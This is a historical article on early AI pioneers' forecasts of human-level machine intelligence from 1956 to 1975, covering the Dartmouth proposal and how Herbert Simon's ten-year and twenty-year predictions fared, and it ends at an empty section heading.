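# Early AI pioneers' predictions of imminent human-level machine intelligence, 1956 to 1975

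## The founding years of AI and the argument from its failed forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name and began to take shape as a field in the summer of 1956, when a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss how to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Over the next two decades, several of the field's founders predicted that machines would match the human mind within years or a few decades, but no such machine appeared by the dates they gave. Some people now cite these failures as a reason to doubt similar forecasts today. Others reply that the pioneers had almost nothing to measure, while today's forecasters have a great deal.

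### Computers and programs of the 1950s

A computer of 1956 filled a room. The IBM 704, one of the most capable on the market, cost $2 million and went to 123 customers, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*. It ran on vacuum tubes and broke down about every eight hours. It could do up to 12,000 floating-point additions (sums of numbers with a fractional part) per second. Its core memory unit held 4,096 words of 36 bits each, which is about 18 kilobytes, or fewer than ten pages of plain text. Users fed in programs on punched cards.

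Most of these machines did arithmetic. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, built its own computer, the JOHNNIAC, and used it for scientific and engineering calculations, according to the Computer History Museum. The founders of AI wanted to use the same machines to work on symbols that stood for something other than quantities, such as a formula in logic or a position in a board game.

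Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon first described in a RAND report of June 1956. The program looked for proofs of theorems in elementary logic by working backwards from each theorem towards formulas it already had. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. For one of them it found a new and better proof, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

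Arthur Samuel of IBM chose checkers (draughts) because its simple rules let him concentrate on learning. His program, which he described in 1959, ran on an IBM 704 and usually took about 30 seconds per move. It listed the legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on, normally looking three moves ahead (counting each side's turn as one) and further where a capture was pending. It scored the position at the end of each sequence, giving heavy weight to the balance of pieces. Then it worked backward from these scores, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the machine, and played the move with the best result.

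The program also learned, in one version by storing the positions it had met in play with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the result was as good as looking six moves ahead. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote the program. The computer started with only the rules, a sense of direction and an unweighted list of board features that might matter.

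Although Samuel's checkers program could beat Samuel himself, his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described it as much improved but still unable to outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work still left a false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

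Newell, Simon and Shaw later wrote the General Problem Solver to try to separate the method of solving problems from any particular subject. It solved puzzles by comparing the present state with the goal, picking out a difference between them and looking for a step that would reduce it. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture on receiving the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), traced many of the program's basic mechanisms to records of people thinking aloud while they solved problems.

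Late in 1960 Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed this work in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a visitor from another planet would find only a few machines doing anything of intellectual standing. Some were proving theorems "of rather undistinguished character", a few were playing games and "occasionally defeating their designers", and some were telling hand-printed letters apart. He still thought this justified great interest, because he expected intelligent problem-solving machines to strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it.

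### Symbolic AI and heuristic search

These programs belong to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules for the machine to manipulate. This approach dominated the field from 1956 to 1975. (Samuel's program learned, but within rules and features that Samuel had written.) Newell and Simon made the strongest claim for the approach in their 1975 lecture. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and by "general" they meant the same scope as human intelligence. The rival idea was a network of simple units that changed its own behaviour in response to reward and punishment. Samuel thought that this could lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off.

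The main technique of symbolic AI was heuristic search, which looks for a solution among many possible sequences of steps and uses rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones. Programmers needed these rules because a complete search would take too long. Samuel estimated that a full exploration of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, which would take a machine considering three billion a second 10²¹ centuries. A rule of thumb may fail on some problems, but Minsky was willing to accept occasional failures in return for better overall performance. Outside small, tidy problems, programs using such rules achieved much less than the founders hoped, which is a large part of why the forecasts failed.

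### The forecasters and what they forecast

Six people matter most to this history. John McCarthy created the programming language LISP and founded the Stanford AI project in 1963. Minsky worked at MIT. Newell and Simon worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and with RAND, and Simon later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950 how a computer could play chess and later took part in the Dartmouth meeting. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made more of the forecasts that gave a date than anyone else.

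Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and most of the entries below follow his account. The four ten-year predictions come from an address that Simon wrote with Newell and delivered in 1957. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from it.

| Date made | Speaker | What the speaker forecast | Date implied |
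|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon, with Newell | A computer as world chess champion; an important new theorem found and proved by computer; computer music of real aesthetic value; most theories in psychology as programs or qualitative statements | 1967 |
| 1957 | Simon, with Newell | Machines able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind | None ("in a visible future") |
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
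| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines that "may surpass us in general intelligence" | Within "our lifetime" (Minsky, then 33, died in 2016) |
| 1962 | Good | A machine able to design better machines, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so roughly 1992 to 1997 |
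| 1970 | Minsky, as *Life* magazine quoted him; he denied saying it | A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

In the strict sense, a forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated or inferable date, and not every row meets that definition. Simon gave no date for his "visible future", and in 1961 Minsky wrote only that something "may" happen. Some of the implied dates had to be calculated. Good's 1959 estimate was 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 13 to 30 years, and it was conditional on the machine being built within a century. The dates for Minsky's 1967 forecast are based on a generation of 25 to 30 years.

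McCarthy and Shannon are missing from the table. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but this is Moravec's later report of a goal, not McCarthy's own forecast. Shannon was more cautious than his colleagues. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came at all.

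### What "human-level" can mean

Human-level machine intelligence is, roughly, the ability of a machine to do the full range of intellectual work a human can. Writers draw the line in different places, as did the forecasters in the table. The *Life* quotation refers to an average human being, with the examples of reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight. Simon's 1960 forecast refers to any work a person can do. This is in most respects a harder target, because people tend to hold jobs that they do better than the average person would. A machine of average ability at everything could not replace a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a harder target still, because it would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and so would have to beat every expert in every field.

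These forecasts use different criteria, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only intellectual activities, so such a machine need not be able to grease a car. Simon distinguished what machines would be technically capable of doing from what it would be economical to have them do, and he expected people to keep a good deal of work on economic grounds. The same machine could therefore make one of these forecasts true and leave another false.

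In the *Life* quotation, a machine goes from average human intelligence to genius in a few months. On that view, forecasts of average intelligence and of ultraintelligence should have nearly the same date. A forecaster who expects slow progress after the average could reasonably date the two milestones decades apart.

### The argument and the main reply

Muehlhauser took up the early forecasts partly because he had encountered the view that AI has been prone to over-hype, and that today's projections are therefore likely to be too optimistic. Written out in steps, the argument is:

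1. Between 1956 and 1975, leading experts in AI forecast human-level machines within years or a few decades.
2. They were wrong.
3. Present forecasts of human-level machines are relevantly like theirs.
4. So present forecasts deserve less belief than they would otherwise get.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical and depend on what the experts said, which target they had in mind, and whether the people in the table spoke for their field or only for themselves. Premise 3 is a comparison, and whether it holds depends mostly on what "relevantly" means. Any two forecasts made sixty years apart are alike in some ways and unlike in others, so a defender of the argument has to name a likeness that helps to explain why the early forecasts failed. Conversable Economist offered one in 2020 when it suggested that the people with the most imagination and expertise in a field may be so excited by its advances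 that they understate its difficulties. If that explains the error in 1957, better tools would not obviously prevent it today. The blog also granted that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove present optimism baseless.

The conclusion is modest. It is consistent with human-level machines being possible, and even near. Many present forecasters give an AI timeline, meaning a date or a spread of probabilities over dates, and for them "less belief" would mean moving some probability from earlier dates to later ones. The four steps don't determine how much, so someone who had put the chance of human-level machines by a certain year at 60 per cent might lower it to 55 or to 15.

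The main reply accepts the history but rejects premise 3. It holds that the early forecasts failed because they lacked the evidence available now. Simon warned his audience in 1957 that examples of successful programs for heuristic problem solving were "still very few". He based his ten-year predictions on those few programs and on the pace of research as he saw it. A forecaster today can begin from years of records of how much computation goes into each system, how successive systems score on the same tests, and how earlier short-range predictions turned out. Such a forecast has empirical grounding, which means support from measured trends, tested shorter-range predictions, and an argued link between the measurements and the forecast. If the early forecasts failed because they lacked this grounding, their failure is weak evidence against forecasts that have it.

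Defenders of the argument can answer that the pioneers also believed they had evidence of rapid progress. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude more difficult than it had two years before. The computer model was the same, so the gain had come from better programs. Critics who reject premise 3 because present forecasters have more numbers must therefore also show that those numbers bear on human-level intelligence in a way that harder problems on an IBM 704 did not.

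## What the Dartmouth proposal promised for one summer

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a meeting at Dartmouth the following year. McCarthy was then an assistant professor at Dartmouth, and Rochester managed information research at IBM. The application gave artificial intelligence its name. It contained a conjecture, a plan and a forecast, but no promise of human-level AI. Even so, people often treat it as the field's first failed forecast. Hertog (2026), in an article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, described it as a proposal to build a machine that could imitate the human mind, and added that the meeting came nowhere near building one.

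### Conjecture, plan, forecast and promise

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) bases the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. The conjecture sets no deadline, so nothing that happened in 1956 could refute it. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* describes it as something the four proposers "hoped to prove", although the proposal treats it as a starting assumption.

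The plan was for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth trying to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. It committed them only to an attempt, so they could carry it out in full without succeeding. The budget was $13,500, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200 each.

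In one sentence of the proposal, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon wrote that they thought a "significant advance" was possible in "one or more of these problems" if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. They did not define "significant". This is a forecast in the strict sense because it has a date, the end of the summer of 1956. It is also cautious, since it required progress on only one problem and applied only if the group worked together.

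The application mentions no machine with human-level intelligence and no date for one. The closest it comes is in the personal research statements that the four proposers attached. Rochester described two ways to give a machine originality and wrote that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". Minsky wrote about a machine that learns by trial and error. He hoped that by the summer of 1956 he would have a model of it "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer", meaning a design and not a working program. Hertog attributes Minsky's sentence to McCarthy and places it just after the idea of imitating the human mind, which makes it read like a schedule for a thinking machine.

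### What the four proposed to study

McCarthy and colleagues listed seven topics:

1. **Computers.** The machines of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them.
2. **Language.** Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. Nobody had yet formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
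3. **Neuron nets.** Researchers had partial results on how to arrange idealised neurons so that they form concepts, but they needed more theory.
4. **The size of a calculation.** A machine can solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer, but this is inefficient. To measure efficiency, researchers would need a theory of how complex different calculations are.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some existing schemes for this deserved further study.
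6. **Abstractions.** It seemed worthwhile to classify the different kinds of abstraction and to describe how a machine could form them from sensory data.
7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking might differ from competent but unimaginative thinking in having some randomness, guided by intuition. The four called this conjecture "clearly incomplete".

Most of these entries are open questions. The first is the boldest because it implies that better programs could achieve a great deal on the computers of the day.

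In his own statement, Shannon proposed to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain, for example to get reliable results from unreliable parts. He also wanted to design simple artificial environments and model brains suited to them, then make both more complex in easy stages. He noted that people who discussed mechanised intelligence usually thought of the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems or writing music, but he preferred to start with simple ones. He warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months.

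Minsky thought his learning machine would progress painfully slowly unless it could form abstractions from what it sensed and connect them to abstractions of its own movements. A machine that did this would build an internal model of its surroundings. It could try out solutions in the model before acting, which would make its behaviour look rather imaginative.

Rochester wanted a machine to solve problems for which its programmer had supplied no adequate rules. He could either find out how the brain does this and copy it, or pick a class of problems that require originality and write a program to solve them. He expected either approach to succeed eventually, but thought it too early to predict how far he would have got by the following summer.

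McCarthy planned to study the relation of language to intelligence. He wanted to construct an artificial language, as concise as English, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress on a problem. He hoped programmers could use this language to get a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks.

### The summer of 1956

Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the meeting in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, largely from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August. In May, McCarthy had told the foundation to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period. Two of the eleven never came, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 people who attended at some point, many of them for a day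 or less. Between three and about eight people attended each daily session.

On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked the group about working on chess together. Minsky strongly opposed this and preferred geometry. Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with artificial intelligence, and Rochester would go along with it if there was nothing better. Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study was willing to tolerate chess, but he was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. The group never settled on a joint project.

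McCarthy later gave several reasons. The foundation provided only half the money, but the main reason, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) adds that the money came through only in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. Robert Morison, who handled the application at the foundation, had called the project a "modest gamble", so the foundation does not seem to have counted on a breakthrough either.

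As McCarthy remembered it, only two of the projects presented had results from working programs: the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon showed during a visit of a few days, and Samuel's checkers program. Alex Bernstein of IBM described an unfinished chess program, and McCarthy responded by inventing what became known as alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move a bad one. Minsky suggested that a geometry program should try to prove only statements that are true in a diagram, which would spare it many dead ends. The British researcher Ross Ashby talked about his homeostat, a machine that rewired itself until it was stable. According to More's notes, the time the homeostat needed to solve a problem rose exponentially with the number of its units.

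Ray Solomonoff wrote and circulated a paper on a machine that would learn to make predictions from examples. Minsky later credited this paper with turning him from neural networks to symbolic methods. Rochester took the geometry idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy got the idea of storing symbols in lists from Newell and Simon and made it the basis of LISP, which he began in 1958.

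McCarthy was openly disappointed. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled thinking that a lot of smart people could make "substantial progress in a summer", and called this "very much over optimistic". He also wrote in 2006 of an unrealised "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI". This is the closest he came to a promise, but he described it as a hope, fifty years later, and he and his colleagues had not put it in the application. At a symposium of AAAI (2006), an association of AI researchers, he said that the workshop had mattered more as a symbol of the new field than for its results, which he had not expected. Ray Solomonoff's summary at the time was harsher. He found the project not very suggestive, and listed among his main gains from it an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is".

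### Did the forecast come true?

Read strictly, the proposal predicted an advance only if a group worked together that summer. McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work", so on this reading the summer did not test the forecast. That is rather generous to the four organisers, because they were in the best position to judge whether the group's members would cooperate.

Without the condition, the forecast probably fails. Newell, Simon and Shaw had developed the Logic Theorist elsewhere, and Gelernter's theorem prover came three years later. The best candidate for an advance made at Dartmouth is Ray Solomonoff's paper, since he wrote it during the eight weeks and it dealt with learning. But he had arrived with an outline of the work, and he did not publish the full theory until 1964.

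The forecast came true if we generously count any work that began or grew at Dartmouth and produced results within a few years. The geometry prover alone was an advance on problems that only humans had been able to solve. The forecasters deserve little credit, though, because almost any active group of researchers would have met a standard that left "significant" undefined, offered several problems to choose from and allowed extra years.

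### Were the predictions "very wrong"?

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the most detailed assessment of the proposal as a prediction. It classifies the proposal as a plan, which it defines as a conditional prediction that people will reach the plan's goal if they carry it out.

They tried to judge the proposal by what people knew in 1955, since hindsight makes old mistakes look obvious, and they found much to admire. The four proposers were as expert as anyone could be about a machine that did not exist, and some of them had learned what was feasible by building working machines. The proposers had also divided the problem into parts, and they knew that trying every possibility was inefficient.

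Armstrong and colleagues also suggested an unstated reason for the proposers' confidence. The four were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and then refining the model, and intelligence looked like another problem of this kind. Computers could already do mathematics that had once required highly skilled people, and the proposers had no clear reason to suspect that English would be much harder. A critic in 1955 could have replied that the early successes had come from the easiest cases, and the proposers should have expressed more uncertainty about which parts would prove difficult. Even so, the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

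They still judge its predictions "very wrong". All the tasks turned out to be much harder than the proposers had claimed, and nobody had completed them even by 2014. In their view, the proposers understood concepts such as language informally, captured part of this understanding in a formal model, and concluded that they could capture all of it.

The verdict does not fit what the proposers wrote. They predicted an advance on at least one problem, so they were not wrong merely because all of the problems remained unfinished in 2014. They also did not claim that the tasks were easy. Rochester called his own "such a hard problem", and the proposers acknowledged in the entry on language that its central idea had no precise formulation. They were too optimistic about what one summer could achieve, as McCarthy conceded, but "very wrong" would fairly describe only the larger hope that he recalled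 in 2006.

The explanation is stronger than the verdict, because the conjecture depends on precise descriptions and the four had few to offer. But some people at Dartmouth saw the danger of vagueness. According to the notes that Solomonoff quotes, Bigelow and McCarthy were very wary of speaking vaguely in the hope of translating the talk into machine language later, while Minsky was content to start from intuition and become more concrete as he went. Later events also give the explanation some support. People now consult AI therapists and fall in love with chatbots, as Hertog notes, so machines can use language well enough for long conversations. Their makers achieved this by training them on enormous amounts of text, without first writing a precise description of how language works.

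When Armstrong posted the study on an online forum as *AI prediction case study 1*, one commenter objected that the proposal was more like an estimate for an industrial project, with a stated scope, staff and schedule, than a long-range prediction. On that view, it should be compared with other ambitious projects, whose organisers often adjust their estimates to fit the deadline and the budget. This seems right. The Dartmouth summer is another example of people overestimating what a project can do in the time available, and it has little bearing on forecasts of human-level machines, because the proposers made none. Muehlhauser begins his list of the earliest published predictions with Simon's address of 1957, and the case that the founders expected human-level AI too soon has to start there too.

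## Simon's ten-year and twenty-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave an address he had written with Allen Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The address contained four predictions for the next ten years and a claim, without a date, that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as people. In 1960 Simon added that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. None of the five dated forecasts came true on time.

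### What Simon told the operations researchers

Simon began by saying that his audience's methods could solve only well-structured problems, those that can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved by a known, practical calculation. He said that most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. A sick-leave policy, for example, is written in words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon and Newell thought that research on heuristics was beginning to explain how people solve such problems, and that programmers could make any large, fast computer show intuition, insight and learning.

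Simon admitted that these were very strong assertions and that he could not give the detailed evidence in a talk, so he listed a few programs instead. One, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to distinguish pictures of the letters O and A. Another was the Logic Theorist, which its makers were also using to predict how people would search for proofs. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Another computer played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. At the University of Illinois, the ILLIAC computer composed music, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

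On the strength of this list and the speed of research, Simon predicted that within ten years:

1. a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

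The extract on Conversable Economist cuts off the fourth prediction at "qualitative statements", but *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) gives the full sentence, which ends "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without those words the prediction says very little, because psychologists already expressed many of their theories as qualitative statements.

Each prediction called for a large advance on something that a program on the list could already do, but some advances were much larger than others. Music composed with the ILLIAC had already pleased one judge, whereas the chess programs had to progress from rudimentary play to beating every human player.

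Simon then made the claim without a date. He said that machines' ability to think, learn and create would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle was "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser found it unclear what this meant. In the closing summary of the address, which Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reprints, Simon connected the phrase with ill-structured problems, so he evidently meant to include an executive's judgement as well as chess and logic. But "coextensive" describes the range of problems and sets no standard of performance, so a machine that handled every kind of problem badly would arguably satisfy it. Without a standard or a date, nobody can judge whether the claim was right, although the ten-year predictions beside it suggest, as Muehlhauser noted, that Simon was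 thinking in decades.

### Scoring the four predictions

| Prediction | What would fulfil it | State in 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | A program beats the best human player in a match | Programs well below master level | 1997 |
| Important new theorem | A program finds and proves a result that mathematicians consider important | Proofs of known theorems in logic | 1996 on a loose reading, 2026 on a strict one |
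| Music of aesthetic value | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable value | A few pieces that some musicians found interesting | No agreed date |
| Psychological theories as programs | More than half of the theories in psychology take this form | A minority approach | Not clearly true of "most"; the approach spread from the late 1970s |

None of Simon and Newell's four predictions had come true as printed by November 1967. In an interview for the magazine *Omni*, *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), Simon maintained that all but the one about chess had come true within the ten years.

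The best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on a website about failed AI forecasts. Simon told Stewart that he had been wrong "by a factor of four" and that a computer would need 40 years to become champion. IBM's Deep Blue matched the revised forecast in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. The match was not for an official title, as Sullivan pointed out, but few people doubted that Kasparov was the best player in the world.

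Deep Blue did not win in the way Simon had hoped. He wanted programs to copy the selective search of grandmasters, who by his account seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, while Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. One of its programmers denied that it was an artificial intelligence project at all, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, report. Simon disagreed. In his half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata argued that the machine had improved since its 1996 match mainly by gaining chess knowledge. Its speed had only doubled. With four or five continuations to consider at each turn, doubling the speed lets a program look about half a turn further ahead, too little to explain the change that grandmasters saw in its play. The prediction specified only the result,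 so it came true in 1997 either way. (Whether a chess champion has to be intelligent in general is another matter.)

In 1994 Simon said he had predicted that a computer would prove a significant theorem. The printed version also required the theorem to be new and the computer to discover it. He named no example. If he was thinking of the Logic Theorist, the theorems it proved were already in *Principia Mathematica*, and it had proved them before he made the prediction.

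Later computer proofs came progressively closer to fulfilling Simon's forecast. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but people supplied the theorem and the strategy, and the computer checked a huge number of cases. In 1996 software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of logic that had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years. The program found the proof itself, but as Sullivan noted, it did not discover the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. Whether the result was "important" is also debatable.

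By May 2026 a candidate met the strict wording of Simon's theorem forecast. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than *n*. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed ε above zero, however small, refutes the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Because Erdős expected the opposite answer, the model can be credited with both the theorem and the proof.

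The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is far more famous. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. It is a less clean test of Simon's prediction than the Erdős result because Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 and Alpöge guided the search, though he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

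The theorem therefore took about 39 years if the Robbins problem counts and more than 68 if it does not. Simon had allowed ten.

Simon's evidence for his music prediction was the ILLIAC Suite and the Computer Cantata, two pieces that composers at the University of Illinois wrote with a computer. He played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what the pieces were, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he told Stewart. But he had predicted that critics would accept the music as having considerable aesthetic value, which is a higher standard than some musicians finding it interesting. More seriously, Simon had reported in the 1957 address that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so the computer had more or less met the weaker standard before he made the prediction.

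Simon conceded to Stewart that one could quibble about the word "most" in his psychology forecast. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found few papers on computer models of thinking in the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to adopt such models. As late as 1969 the centre was running no simulations of thought. This was partly because debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours that the centre's computer ran in an average week of 1965–66. Simon wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein that even at his own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers", which is hard to reconcile with the score he gave his own forecast. Computer models of the mind became popular only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s.

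Anyone could have checked these results at the end of 1967. Simon's twenty-year forecast then still had thirteen years to run.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon first published his forecast that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" in 1960, which made the deadline 1980. People often quote the sentence from his later book, *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), and therefore give it the wrong deadline. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, for example, dates the prediction to 1965 and the expected arrival of such machines to 1985.

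Muehlhauser quoted the surrounding passage from the 1960 text, in which Simon considered what jobs people would have in twenty years. Simon expected machines to be technologically capable of any work, but he thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and in face-to-face services. People would do less of an organisation's daily work and more maintenance of the system that did it.

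Comparative advantage is the economic idea that people should do the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if someone else is better at everything. Simon gave his own illustration in another 1960 piece, the essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) discusses at length. Suppose a computer is a hundred times faster than an executive at making investment decisions, but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances.

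Suppose an executive can make one investment decision or settle one grievance per hour, while a computer can make a hundred investment decisions or settle ten grievances. A firm has ten hours of executives' time, one hour of computer time and ten grievances to settle. If the computer settles the grievances, the executives can make ten investment decisions. If the executives settle them, the computer can make a hundred. The firm therefore makes 90 more investment decisions by giving the grievances to the executives, even though the computer settles grievances ten times faster.

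The executives' jobs depend on computer time being scarce. If computer time costs $10 an hour, the computer can settle a grievance for $1, so a firm that can buy unlimited time will not pay an executive more than $1 an hour to do the same thing. In 1960, a large computer cost millions of dollars, so Simon had good reason to expect firms to ration its time.

In this example the computer can do both jobs. Simon's remarks about comparative advantage likewise limit his forecast of which jobs people would hold, but not his forecast of what machines could do.

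### Did Simon mean human-level machines?

Muehlhauser thought it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many areas. But people would have a comparative advantage in something even if computers were better at everything, unless the computers were better by the same factor at every task. Simon's expectation is therefore not evidence that he expected machines to fall short of human level.

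A better argument for the milder reading is that Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural. He may have imagined a different specialised machine for each job, none with anything like the range of a human mind, in which case complete automation would not require a machine with general intelligence.

Simon's essay on the corporation makes even this reading hard to maintain. In the passages Langlois quotes, Simon expected that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He also wrote that duplicating the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities was "not far off", and that it would be surprising if this took more than a decade. He was therefore predicting something close to human-level intelligence by 1970, at least for intellectual work, which is a bolder forecast than the sentence usually quoted.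 He thought the eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace.

The forecast about capability had not come true by 1980 or 1985. In a 1993 history that Muehlhauser quotes, Daniel Crevier judged that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier. The commercial successes of the following decade were expert systems, programs that captured how specialists make decisions in a narrow area. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but it could not have done most of the other jobs in the company.

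Simon did not retreat from the principle. In 1983, between the two supposed deadlines, he said in an interview, *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983), that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. This was a claim about what is possible, and it set no date. In 1997, 17 years after machines were supposed to be capable of any human work, he and Munakata conceded in their commentary on Deep Blue that computers were "still far behind people" in complex everyday environments.

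Langlois nevertheless thinks that the predictions in the essay on the corporation hold up remarkably well. Simon expected people to move from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service, and Langlois recognises this as the service economy of the late twentieth century. He also argues that asking whether Simon was wrong about duplicating the brain obscures the role of economics. It is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build a machine that can handle any surroundings. Railway companies, for instance, laid tracks so that locomotives would not have to cross rough ground.

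Langlois's praise is fair when applied to Simon's economic forecast. His argument could also explain why no company would have wanted to sell an all-purpose mechanical worker in 1980, but Simon had forecast that people would know how to build machines for all that work, and they did not. Simon was also partly right about jobs for the wrong reason. He expected people to keep certain jobs because machines would be more useful elsewhere, but in many cases people kept them because no machine could do the work. Both causes lead to much the same pattern of employment, so the pattern does little to support Simon's view of what machines would be able to do.

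### Bellman, Berliner and Simon's defence

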